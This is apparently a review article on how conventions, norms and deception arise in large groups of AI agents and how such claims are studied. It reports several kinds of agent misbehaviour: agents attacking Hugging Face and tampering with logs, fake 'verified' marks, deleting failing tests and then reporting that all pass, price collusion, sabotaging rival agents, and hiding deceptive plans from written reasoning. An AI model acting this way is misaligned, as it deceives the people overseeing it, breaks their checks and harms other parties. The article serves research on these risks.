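# Deception and Norm Formation in Large Collectives of AI Agents: What Is New and How It Is Studied

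## What counts as a norm and as deception among AI agents

Large groups of AI agents can settle on shared ways of working, rebuke members that break a rule, and mislead one another or the people and programs that check their work. Researchers describe these events with the terms "convention", "norm" and "deception", which come from the study of human societies. Each term has conditions, and neither a log full of identical behaviour nor one false sentence in a message is enough to meet them.

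### Agents and collectives

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can act over many steps. On its own, a language model only continues a text. It scores every possible next word or word fragment, and a program picks one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that another program, the harness, turns the model into an agent. The harness writes the prompt, reads the model's answer, runs any tool the answer calls for, such as a web search or a computer command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This cycle of reasoning, acting and observing repeats without a person steering each step.

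A collective is a set of AI agents that can affect one another. A company may assign a hundred agents to one software project, or an experimenter may pair agents in a game. Agents with different owners may meet on a website or in a market. Sometimes agents share an environment that nobody planned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

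One agent can influence another in three ways: by sending it a direct message, by writing to a board or file that others read, or by leaving a trace in the environment, such as a renamed folder or a changed price, that other agents come across in their own work and react to. Traces are easy to overlook because a search through the messages will not find them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes measuring influence as a flow of information. Researchers who can only observe the agents calculate how much one agent's actions reveal about another's. If they can intervene, they change what one agent does and look for a change in the other. Intervention gives much better evidence, since two agents built on the same model may act alike without any contact.

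### Habit, convention and social norm

Suppose fifty agents work in one shared folder, and by evening every file name begins with the date. The agents may do this out of habit, because date-first names were common in their model's training data, and they would use them even in an empty folder. They may do it by convention, each putting the date first because the others do and a common pattern makes files easy to find. Or they may do it because agents that name files differently are rebuked on the message board. The storage tool may also reject every other kind of name. Anagnou and Salge call this last case environmental scaffolding, and repeat a comparison with animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water source.

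The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 built it on coordination problems: situations in which several joint choices would serve everyone and the difficulty is to arrive at the same one. If two agents each gain 1 point when their naming patterns match and nothing when they differ, date-first and topic-first names are equally good, and once both agents use one pattern neither gains by switching alone. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition, a regularity R in a recurring situation is a convention when the following points hold and are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

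- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects the others to conform;
- all have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone wants general conformity to R, so long as at least all but one conform;
- everyone would want general conformity to some rival regularity on the same terms, where nobody could follow both at once.

The last condition makes a convention arbitrary, and it excludes eating and sleeping, which are regular but have no alternative. Lewis's requirement of common knowledge is harder to apply to AI agents. Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that people need not know of an alternative. In his example, an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one still speaks it by convention, because history could have given it another. Burge's version suits agents better, since a researcher can test it without knowing what the agents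 know, by restarting the folder many times and checking whether topic-first names sometimes win. Cailin O'Connor has since argued that arbitrariness comes in degrees, so a pattern that wins 95 runs in 100 would be only slightly conventional.

A convention needs little policing, because whoever breaks it already loses by doing so. Social norms govern behaviour that members have a reason to avoid. Let the rule now be that every file name must end in a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that lets readers detect damage. Computing it costs the writer extra steps and helps only the readers, so each agent would do best by skipping it while the rest comply. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game, and it is the kind of situation for which the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines a social norm. On her account a large enough part of the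 population must know that the rule exists and applies. Its members must also prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two expectations:

- an empirical expectation, that enough others follow the rule;
- a normative expectation, that enough others expect them to follow it, perhaps with sanctions behind the expectation.

A norm differs from a habit because the preference for following it is conditional. Someone who came to think that others had dropped the rule would no longer want to follow it, whereas people brush their teeth whatever they expect their neighbours to do.

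A sanction is a cost or rebuke that one agent imposes on another for breaking a rule. Bicchieri does not require sanctions: some members comply because they accept the expectation as legitimate, and others only because punishment may follow. It follows that an agent which adds the checksum solely because its operator threatens to shut it down, whatever the other agents do, is obeying an order and not a norm. For a sanction to work, the agent must also have what Anagnou and Salge call a stake, something whose loss or gain changes its behaviour. If harsher rebukes bring longer apologies and no more checksums, the rebukes are not acting on any stake. (A group whose members also punish those who let rule-breakers off has a metanorm.)

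Not everyone ranks expectations above enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises the view of Geoffrey Brennan and his co-authors that the distinctive feature of a norm is that group members hold one another accountable. Lewis accepted that conventions tend to become norms, since people reproach those who let others down. Margaret Gilbert replies that a tendency is not enough, because she thinks even conventions are essentially normative. The disagreement matters less for a study of agents than it might seem, because the explanations predict different behaviour when an experimenter changes the conditions.

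| Why the names match | The agent works alone | The others change their practice | Rebukes stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Same name as before | Same name as before | Same name as before |
| Convention | Any workable pattern may appear | The agent changes too | The agent keeps the pattern, since matching still pays |
| Social norm | The agent leaves out the checksum | The agent stops complying | The agent complies less, unless the expectation alone is enough |

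Real groups will often mix these. A trained habit may supply the pattern that a convention then fixes, and rebukes may come later still.

Counting compliant file names can also miss a norm. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They were avoiding a norm of reciprocity that they believed was in force. An agent that moves its work to a private folder, where nobody looks at file names, might likewise be avoiding a naming norm.

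Bicchieri defines norms in terms of beliefs and preferences, but she treats these as dispositions that appear when circumstances change and do not require conscious thought. Her definition therefore does not rule out software. A researcher can test for such a disposition by showing an agent a folder in which the other agents have dropped the checksum and seeing whether it drops the checksum too. Anagnou and Salge go further and define norms by group behaviour alone.

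### Deception and what resembles it

An agent deceives when it causes another party to believe something the agent thinks is false, in pursuit of some goal. Suppose agents sharing a folder add "verified" to a file's name after checking it, and other agents skip files marked this way. One agent then marks a file that was never checked. This is deception only if the agent believed the file was unchecked and added the mark to make others think otherwise, in pursuit of some goal.

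An agent that misreads a log and so causes another agent to believe something false has deceived it in the dictionary sense of the word. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that many philosophers hold that deceiving must be intentional and use "mislead" for the wider class. Usage varies more in writing on AI. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates behavioural deception, a broad category that can include hallucinated facts, from strategic deception, which serves a goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) excludes error and hallucination from the deception it aims to detect. A published "deception rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

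Confabulation is harder to spot. When asked afterwards why it added the mark, the agent may give a fluent reason that played no part in the act. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a guessing game to show how this can happen. A user tells a model to pick a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "done". If the software always takes the highest-scoring next word, every run reaches the same state. If the software then draws the model's final answer, which reveals the number, at random according to the scores, different runs can give different numbers. No run can have held its own number beforehand, because all the runs were identical until that answer. An agent may likewise form its reason for an act only when somebody asks for it.

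Smith and colleagues examined a role-play test in which the prompt casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility, and the President asks it about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well and included stage directions about its posture and gaze. The test would score this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the scene to be real. An actor who speaks false lines does not deceive an audience that knows it is watching a play. In a collective, however, the other agents may not know that one of them is playing a role. An agent instructed to play a saboteur still creates a false belief in any agent that trusts the file name. The instruction does matter when judging where the goal came from. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows for a goal supplied from outside, but following such a goal is not evidence that the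 model developed a deceptive strategy of its own.

Silence is the most disputed case. If the agent leaves the mark off and never mentions the missing check, its readers lack a fact but believe nothing false, so some philosophers would say they have not been deceived. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that one can also deceive by omission, by letting a false belief stand. The agent would do this if the whole group already assumed that every file in the folder had passed. A cautious researcher will count silence as deception only in that case, and only if the transcript (the record of the agent's actions, messages and, where kept, its written reasoning) shows that the agent knew of the assumption. True statements can also deceive, as when an agent deletes the failing tests and then names its file "all tests passed".

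Finally, definitions differ on whether deception has to succeed. In ordinary English, someone has deceived you only if you believe the falsehood, but *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) and Smith and colleagues count any deliberate attempt. When agents check one another's work, attempts can far outnumber successes, so it is best to record the two separately.

### Whether a model can believe or intend anything

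These distinctions depend on what the agent believed and what it was trying to achieve. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions in the relevant sense, and describes the temptation to weaken the definition of deception until models meet it. Peter Park and colleagues do roughly this. They define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which does not require the system to believe anything. Their definition works well enough for sorting risks, but it does not explain why a system produced a falsehood, so it gives little help in predicting when the system will do so again.

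Shkolnikov argues against judging deception by output alone, using the example of a program that flips two coins. One coin decides whether the program writes that it will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it writes that it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, it writes that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like a plan to deceive, but the program did not choose concealment for its effect on anybody. The remedy is to compare a trader who has used a tip, and gains by denying it, with one who has not, and gains nothing by falsely confessing. A model that favours false reports equally in both situations is unreliable, while one that favours them mainly where they protect its gains is responding to the advantage of misleading someone. Shkolnikov would measure this preference using the model's scores for each possible answer. Researchers who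 cannot see the scores can approximate them by repeating the run many times.

Smith and colleagues derive a similar test from animal behaviour. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that suggests a conditioned response rather than an attempt to change the owner's mind. The equivalent test in the shared folder is to tell the agents that every file will now get a fresh check regardless of its name, and see whether the false "verified" marks stop.

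*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent capable of misleading another party on purpose has to represent that the party can be wrong. It cites Thilo Hagendorff's finding that GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies that older models could not. But Shkolnikov observes that Hagendorff's prompts spelled out what the other party knew and supplied a goal that required deception. The results show that a model can deceive when the task calls for it, but not that it will.

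Asking a model what it believes may not reveal its beliefs. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has models rate how likely their own answers are to be true, but does not treat the ratings as direct evidence of an internal belief. Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim, and concluded that the false statement was better described as sincere. Goals are no easier to identify. An observer can guess that an animal wants food or safety, but there is no agreed list of drives for language models. In plain conversation, a model only talks, so when two of its statements conflict, no action shows which one to believe.

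Their working answer draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. This approach can never settle some questions, since several sets of beliefs and goals may predict the same conduct. But investigators can still look for actions that contradict an agent's statements, which are the most convincing evidence, and agents with tools take many more actions than chatbots do. Suppose an agent marks a file as checked, but the command log shows no check, and the agent notes in its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before acting) that reviewers skip marked files. The false mark is then deception in any sense that matters to the other agents.

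An explicit plan to mislead in an agent's written reasoning is generally enough to label its behavior deceptive. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty, because written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and Smith and colleagues expect that more capable models may learn to leave such plans out. Agents may also target the records themselves. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs.

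### The evidence a claim must supply

For a claim that agents formed a convention or a norm:

- The agents' actions grew more alike. What they say about the rule does not count, since agents may apologise and promise to change without changing.
- The same agents, run without contact (the isolated baseline), do not show the pattern, or show it less.
- An agent's behaviour shifts when the researcher changes what it sees the others do.
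- For a convention, repeated runs from similar starting points sometimes settle on a different pattern.
- For a social norm, following the rule costs the agent something, and there are signs that agents expect compliance of one another. If the claim includes enforcement, sanctions change later actions.

For a claim that an agent deceived:

- A statement, a file name or a silence was misleading, judged against a record that the agent could not alter.
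- The transcript shows that the agent had the correct information at the time.
- The misleading version served a goal, and appears less often where misleading would gain nothing.
- The researcher has looked for the source of that goal in the prompt, the assigned role and the training.
- The other party acted on the false belief. Otherwise the claim is one of attempted deception.

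## How these collectives differ from those studied earlier

Researchers were studying norms and misleading signals in artificial groups decades before language models existed. Their agents were much simpler: programs that followed hand-written rules, programs that learned small games by trial and error, and robots whose controllers evolved over generations. The experimenters chose what each agent could do and what it could gain or lose. Today's AI agents still usually get their goals from somebody, but their possible actions are far less restricted.

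### Rules, rewards and robots

In Robert Axelrod's 1986 norms game, simulated players decided whether to cheat and whether to punish cheating they saw. Later simulations modelled players' psychology in more detail. *Punish and Voice* simulates a public-goods game, in which members pay into a pot that benefits the whole group. Each agent pays a fixed amount or nothing. The probability that it pays depends on its own interest and the strength of the norm, and changes with the behaviour it observes.

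Enforcement was just as explicit. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* describes a controller that blocks forbidden actions, and agents that apply rewards and penalties. Researchers usually said a norm had emerged once a preset share of the population had adopted the behaviour, and Anagnou and Salge report thresholds from 35 to 100 per cent. These simulations can show whether a norm spreads, but they cannot reveal a norm that the programmer never thought of.

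With reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, researchers no longer had to write strategies by hand. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built a game called Gathering, in which two players move around a small grid and earn 1 point for each apple. The eight available actions are four steps, two turns, standing still and firing a beam. Two hits remove a player temporarily, but hitting someone earns no points. The experimenters varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, players fired more often where apples were scarce or removal lasted long. The experimenters had not programmed aggression as a strategy, but they had included the beam among the actions and could measure aggression by counting shots.

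The early evidence on misleading signals came from experiments with robots. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved small colonies of robots that could signal with lights as they searched for food in an arena that also held poison. Useful signals evolved when genetically similar robots competed as colonies. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, deceptive signals evolved and the colonies did worse.

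In *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, a follow-up by Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), the robots at first flashed blue light at random. Since successful robots gathered at the food, their light revealed where it was, and selection soon favoured robots that stayed unlit near it. According to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, about 60% of the robots never lit up near food after some 500 generations, while about 10% still did so most of the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that the signal never vanished because robots gained less from hiding their light as it became less informative. None of these robots aimed to mislead, so this is deception only under definitions that do not require intent.

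### From 25 characters to a million accounts

Generative Agents, a simulated town that Park and colleagues presented in 2023, had 25 characters run by a language model. The software recorded everything each character experienced, retrieved the relevant parts, condensed them into more general reflections and used these to plan the character's day. In the best-known episode, a user's prompt supplied the plan for a Valentine's Day party, but the characters passed on the invitations themselves. Several turned up at the right time, though some were late.

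Larger populations followed quickly, and van Duijn and colleagues describe the main ones. Project Sid (2024) put up to 1,000 agents into the game Minecraft, where they took up trades, followed tax rules and spread religious ideas. AgentSociety (2025) has more than 10,000 agents in a simulated city with jobs and transport. OASIS (2024) simulates social media platforms with up to a million agents, but not all of them are active at once, and some of their actions don't use a language model. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of how much interaction took place. How often the model ran and how many others each agent could reach are more useful measures.

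Unlike these simulations of people, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working agents. The differences from earlier research matter most in the records of such agents.

### What a language model brings to the group

Unlike a hand-written agent, which starts with only what its programmer gives it, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text about people who follow rules, break them and punish one another. As a result, the model can act as though something matters to it because it mattered to the people in the text. Anagnou and Salge call this "emulated stake". They cite an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted at a simulated meeting on a question with no right answer, after their peers had argued for the other option. Although nobody had offered the models points for agreeing, five of the six conformed more when the ballot carried names,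 when the vote would count in a performance review, and when the peers were colleagues they would keep working with.

This means that agents can bring a norm into the experiment rather than form it there. Project Sid's agents may have worked out taxation among themselves, or they may have reproduced what every model learns in training about villages and taxes. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that emergence and retrieval are hard to tell apart in such simulations. It helps to test agents in isolation as a baseline, and to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, the later training that shapes its behavior. Asking the agents about the norm helps much less. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that all the models tested understood, in the abstract, that sources have their own incentives and that consensus need not be evidence, but were not disposed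 to act on this unprompted.

Language also makes the set of possible rules open-ended. Earlier systems coordinated through explicit protocols, while *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes coordination among language-model agents as emerging from dialogue. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Most groups fought. In several runs with the model Claude Mythos 5, however, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest, which no experimenter had listed as an option, and the losers gave up the program to the winner. Because the possible rules are open-ended, researchers have no predefined action to count, as they did with the beam. They have to decide which messages and actions are instances of a rule, preferably in writing and before seeing how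 the runs end, because anyone who looks for norms in thousands of messages will find some.

The contest also shows the value of readable reasoning. The agent whose language was likely to win reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". This is direct, though fallible, evidence that it expected the others to object to a rigged test. The learning programs in Gathering left only numbers. Hand-written agents were more transparent than either, since anyone could read their complete rules. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) argues that earlier methods for handling roles and norms are hard to apply to black-box systems because researchers cannot reason about such systems, even when they behave realistically.

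### Copies in a shared workspace

Copies of a model tend to do the same thing in the same situation, and in a log this could be mistaken for a convention or a conspiracy. When 30 agents built on one Anthropic model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to share a computer system of limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

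Earlier research also used copies, including the genetically similar robots. In the newer collectives, the copies share dispositions that nobody wrote down, so researchers cannot subtract their effects in advance. Thirty copies in one run provide far fewer than thirty independent observations, so a study needs many separate runs and preferably several models. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different histories and makers.

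Shared tools and storage make it hard to keep agents apart. In a pricing game, Anthropic gave between three and eight competing sellers a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. An isolated baseline therefore needs separate files and accounts as well as closed message channels.

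Tools also change how agents can sanction one another. In Gathering, the designers fixed the effect of a hit. Anthropic's quarrelling agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' programs. Most of this was sabotage in pursuit of a task rather than enforcement of a rule, so a study has to record both that an agent harmed another and why.

### The case that the dynamics are old

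None of this shows that groups of AI agents follow new laws. Their materials could be new and their behaviour familiar, and the best evidence for that view comes from El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*. They ran about 10,000 communities, mostly of 32 agents, which exchanged messages for eight rounds about a mathematics problem or a political statement. Each agent held one of two opinions, written as +1 or −1. The researchers then borrowed the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain how the tiny magnets in a piece of iron line up. In its basic form, the probability that agent *i* holds opinion +1 in the next round is

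P(sᵢ = +1) = σ(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ)

Here sⱼ is the opinion of agent *j*, and Jᵢⱼ is +1 if agents *i* and *j* are friendly, −1 if they are unfriendly and 0 if they have no contact. The number β sets how strongly the other agents influence agent *i*, gᵢ is agent *i*'s own leaning, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose an agent has no leaning of its own and four friendly neighbours, three in favour and one against, and β is 0.5. The neighbours' opinions sum to 2, multiplying by β gives 1, and σ(1) gives a 73% chance that the agent will be in favour.

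This basic version predicted some models hardly better than chance. The agents gave some weight to any neighbour's opinion, even an unfriendly one's, so El and colleagues fitted separate weights for friendly and unfriendly ties. The revised equation predicted an agent's next opinion with 75 to 86% accuracy. Always predicting that opinions stay the same would score 50% on this measure. The equation also worked on network shapes it had not been fitted to, and it was about 80% accurate on groups of 64 agents that mixed two more advanced models, GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. El and colleagues also estimate that the communities are below a critical point, a concept from physics. Groups below this point do not stay undecided.

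Other old theories seem to carry over. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) cites work in which a voter model, a standard model of how opinions spread between neighbours, reproduced how language-model agents reach consensus. Calvano and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that simple learning algorithms could fix prices without an agreement, keeping them high and punishing undercutting with temporary price wars. For deception, the relevant theory is signalling theory from biology. *Maynard Smith revisited* describes the handicap principle, according to which a signal must burden the sender to be honest, and an experiment in which blue jays stayed honest only while that burden was high. Adding "verified" to a file name takes an agent almost no effort, so the theory predicts that the mark will lose its value wherever the agents' interests conflict. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) concludes that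 anyone who connects several language-model components has built a multi-agent system and should consult the existing literature on such systems.

This is a strong case for situations with a few known options, but a weaker one for open-ended situations. The equation takes the two opinions and the network as given, so it could not have predicted that quarrelling agents would propose a contest. Even when the options are known, it forecasts the mix of outcomes better than any single outcome. When El and colleagues ran the same community four times with only chance varying, the runs often ended differently.

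### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

The main opposing argument is about safety. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that groups of agents create risks that testing agents one at a time will miss. They sort the failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, which can happen even if each serves its owner perfectly, because the owners want different things. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, as in a market. They also list seven factors that make such failures more likely, including private information, which lets agents deceive, and errors that spread through a network or occur in many similar agents at once.

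*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that checking each part of a system separately cannot guarantee that the whole is safe. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send anything out, and another can send email but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. The proof is deliberately minimal and needs only three capabilities, one of which requires the other two jointly. According to Anderson, a hacking group exploited this weakness in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude, Anthropic's model, break the work into harmless-looking pieces and passed these to other copies of Claude.

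*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to advise a client whose aims invited misconduct. In two others, a software team had to balance a target such as low cost against harm to people. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, but they still scored 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' work as less ethical.

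The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers split up the work, and agents with narrow tasks lost sight of ethical limits that nobody had written into their part. Colleagues ignored emails from agents that raised concerns, then stopped writing to them. The colleagues may only have dropped contacts who were no help with the task. This looks like ostracism, but it doesn't establish a norm against objecting, because nothing in the result shows that the colleagues expected one another to do it.

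The gap is not universal. With the newer Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consultancy and in a task about treating sepsis, but stayed the same size in a task about recommending news. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models, one of which scored low on ethics even when working alone. All of these models date from 2025. The results support the claim that good behaviour in one agent does not guarantee good behaviour in a team, but not the stronger claim that teams are always worse.

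The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Game theory has always included groups whose members each act sensibly and produce a bad result, so finding such a group does not prove that its dynamics are new. The physics also supports testing groups. When El and colleagues removed the influence of neighbours from their equation, its predictions fell to about chance for three of the four main models. A known equation may describe a group well, but researchers still have to observe the group interacting to estimate the equation's parameters.

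### Who supplied the stakes

Anagnou and Salge raise a different objection to most experiments on norms among AI agents, whichever side they seem to support. The experimenters usually tell the agents what to care about. In the naming game, the prompt states how many points a match earns. In a game about donations by Vallinder and Hughes, each agent wrote its own strategy in a sentence, but the prompt told it to finish with as many units as possible. The results then follow largely from the payoffs, much as older models predict. Such experiments show that AI agents can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but not which norms they would form without one. Experiments on people also set payoffs, but psychologists already know a good deal about what people care about outside the laboratory.

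Studies without payoffs, by contrast, tend to lack a group that could maintain a norm. In a conformity test by Zhu and colleagues, a model often dropped a correct answer after reading that everyone else had given a wrong one. The other participants were lines of text in the prompt, so they could not react to the model.

In one simulation that comes closer, Masumori and Ikegami told agents only that they would die if their energy fell below zero. Under extreme scarcity, agents built on the strongest models attacked others at rates of over 80%. The result resembles the one in Gathering, except that nobody had set a reward. But the word "die" itself implies a stake, and models are trained on many stories about what desperate characters do.

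Anagnou and Salge suggest running matched experiments, one with an explicit payoff and one with only a loose instruction such as "get a good deal", and comparing the norms that form. A researcher would then remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another to see whether the pattern depends on them. Repeated runs matter as much here as they do for conventions, because social pressure can also lead every group to the same norm. High-speed trading firms, for example, all seek the fastest connection that technology allows because the others do, and no firm could keep to a slower custom. Some of these tests could use logs from real deployments to rebuild a past situation and replay it with a channel cut.

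The criticism is weaker for deployed agents, because operators do give them targets, and a norm that forms around an assigned target can still cause harm. It is a stronger objection to using laboratory results to predict what agents will do when their instructions are vague.

### Established and conjectural differences

The best-established differences are practical. Copies of a model make the same choices without any contact, agents coordinate through storage and public listings when their messages are cut off, and they adopt arrangements that no experimenter listed. Research has also established that a team can behave worse than the same model working alone, for some models and tasks. The evidence that models bend to social pressure is strong, but the source of the tendency is less certain. Instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, reduced conformity in the test by Zhu and colleagues.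 This suggests that the tendency comes from the human text that models learn from first, though Anagnou and Salge offer this as an interpretation.

It is not yet clear whether size alone changes anything. Anthropic had 45 agents search for software flaws together, and they found 266, against 21 for agents working separately. The group also used about four times as much computing, measured in text processed, and searched more of the code. In the code that both searched, they found flaws at a similar rate for the effort. Anthropic predicts that specialised, cooperating groups will outperform agents working separately. Anderson's argument that runaway groups will drift towards more ambitious goals is more speculative. He calls the evidence from the Hugging Face attack mixed, since those agents kept to the modest aim of getting the answers to their tests.

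The largest gap concerns norms that agents form for themselves. Anagnou and Salge found that most published studies were not designed to check whether a pattern depends on the agents' reactions to one another, or whether repeated runs can settle on a different pattern. The idea that AI agents bring norms of their own to a collective is plausible, but it will remain a conjecture until someone runs both checks on a group of agents that have not been told what to value.

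## Choosing the population, the setting and the baseline

Before running any agents, a researcher has to decide which model or models to use, what to tell the agents, how much they can remember, what they will do together and how often to repeat it. A researcher who counts every agent as a separate observation, or doesn't test what the agents would have done alone, may see a norm where there is none.

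### One run is one observation

Suppose 1,000 agents share a folder, and by evening all of them begin file names with the date. Because the agents could see one another's files, this run counts as one observation rather than 1,000. If the first few agents had started with the topic, all 1,000 might have done the same. Estimating how often agents settle on the date requires repeated runs, each with an empty folder and fresh agents.

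Survey statisticians have a formula for samples whose members resemble one another. If *n* agents are correlated to a degree ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 1,000 agents and a weak correlation of 0.1, this comes to 9.9. Adding 9,000 more agents to the same run would raise it only to just under 10, whereas nine more runs of 1,000 would raise it to 99.

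The number of runs needed depends on the claim. If all of *n* runs end the same way, the true chance of a different ending could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. That is 63% after three runs, 26% after ten and about 5% after sixty. After three matching runs, a rival convention could therefore still be common. With a budget for 3,000 agents, researchers will usually learn more from sixty groups of 50 than from three groups of 1,000. However, Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that outcomes change nonlinearly with group size, so a study should cover several sizes. Small groups are easier to run many times; Anthropic, for example, ran its conflict between three agents 120 times for each model.

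### What the agents would do without contact

The isolated baseline keeps the model, prompts, tools and starting files the same and removes only the contact between agents. Any agreement that remains comes from habits the agents already share.

Such agreement can be extensive. In Anthropic's group of 30 agents, 18 chose the same branch name, although they had come online at the same moment and had little chance to copy one another. Those 18 form 153 pairs (18 × 17 / 2) out of the group's 435 (30 × 29 / 2), so at least 35% of all pairs agreed. The figure would be 50% if the other 12 had all shared a second name. To measure the effect of contact, a study should compare connected agents with the same agents working in separate repositories. If they agree 35% of the time when separate and 36% when connected, contact has added almost nothing. Comparing them with random choice would wrongly credit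 nearly all the agreement to a norm, because a branch can have almost any name and random agreement is therefore close to zero. Anthropic reports no control run with separate repositories, so its 35% is only a rough guide to the baseline, taken from one group.

Better evidence comes from a writers' workshop in which Anthropic's agents wrote short fiction and criticised one another's work. Several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although they had no guidance on what to write about. Agents in different runs had no contact, so the repeated title must come from something they had in common from the start. Agents that can communicate may still make similar choices. When Anthropic asked a group to work together and each create something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays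 of light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

Agents can also change their behaviour at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Anthropic's agents played it repeatedly and could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which reduced their total reward. This could be the sudden collapse of a norm, but each agent may also have reached the decision alone, since an agent that knows which round is the last can work out that cooperating then earns no future goodwill. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined strategies that models had written separately for similar games and found that nearly all the selfish ones defected in the final round. A researcher can check for this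 explanation by having each agent play alone against a scripted opponent and seeing whether the agents still defect in the same round.

Cutting all contact between agents also removes the text they would have read in one another's messages, and that text may itself change what they do. In an intermediate condition, the researcher gives each agent messages recorded in an earlier run, so the agent reads the same kind of material but gets no replies. If the pattern still appears, it does not depend on agents reacting to one another.

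Each prompt needs its own baseline. Willis and colleagues measured how much a model's strategies differed from one another, on a scale where strategies with random responses would score 1. When they told Claude Haiku 4.5 to be exploitative in a public-goods game, its 512 strategies were nearly interchangeable, scoring 0.2. The score was 1.5 when they told it to be collective.

### Models, prompts, memory and setting

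Using a single model makes causes easier to trace, since any difference between agents must come from their roles, their experience or chance. It also maximizes shared habits. Agreement is more impressive in a mixed group, which is also closer to what agents will meet outside the laboratory. But with mixed groups, the researcher has to separate the effect of the model from that of the role. The safest design starts with single-model groups, then moves to mixed groups in which every model takes a turn in every role.

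The choice of model can matter more than the instructions. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game under three prompts, which told the agents to form teams, prescribed the types of team, or put one agent in charge as CEO. Changing the prompt made little difference, but changing the model did. Agents built on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 got few of their proposed changes into the common code. Agents built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs in, largely because they kept to their own files. A researcher who counted only accepted changes could have mistaken this avoidance for good coordination.

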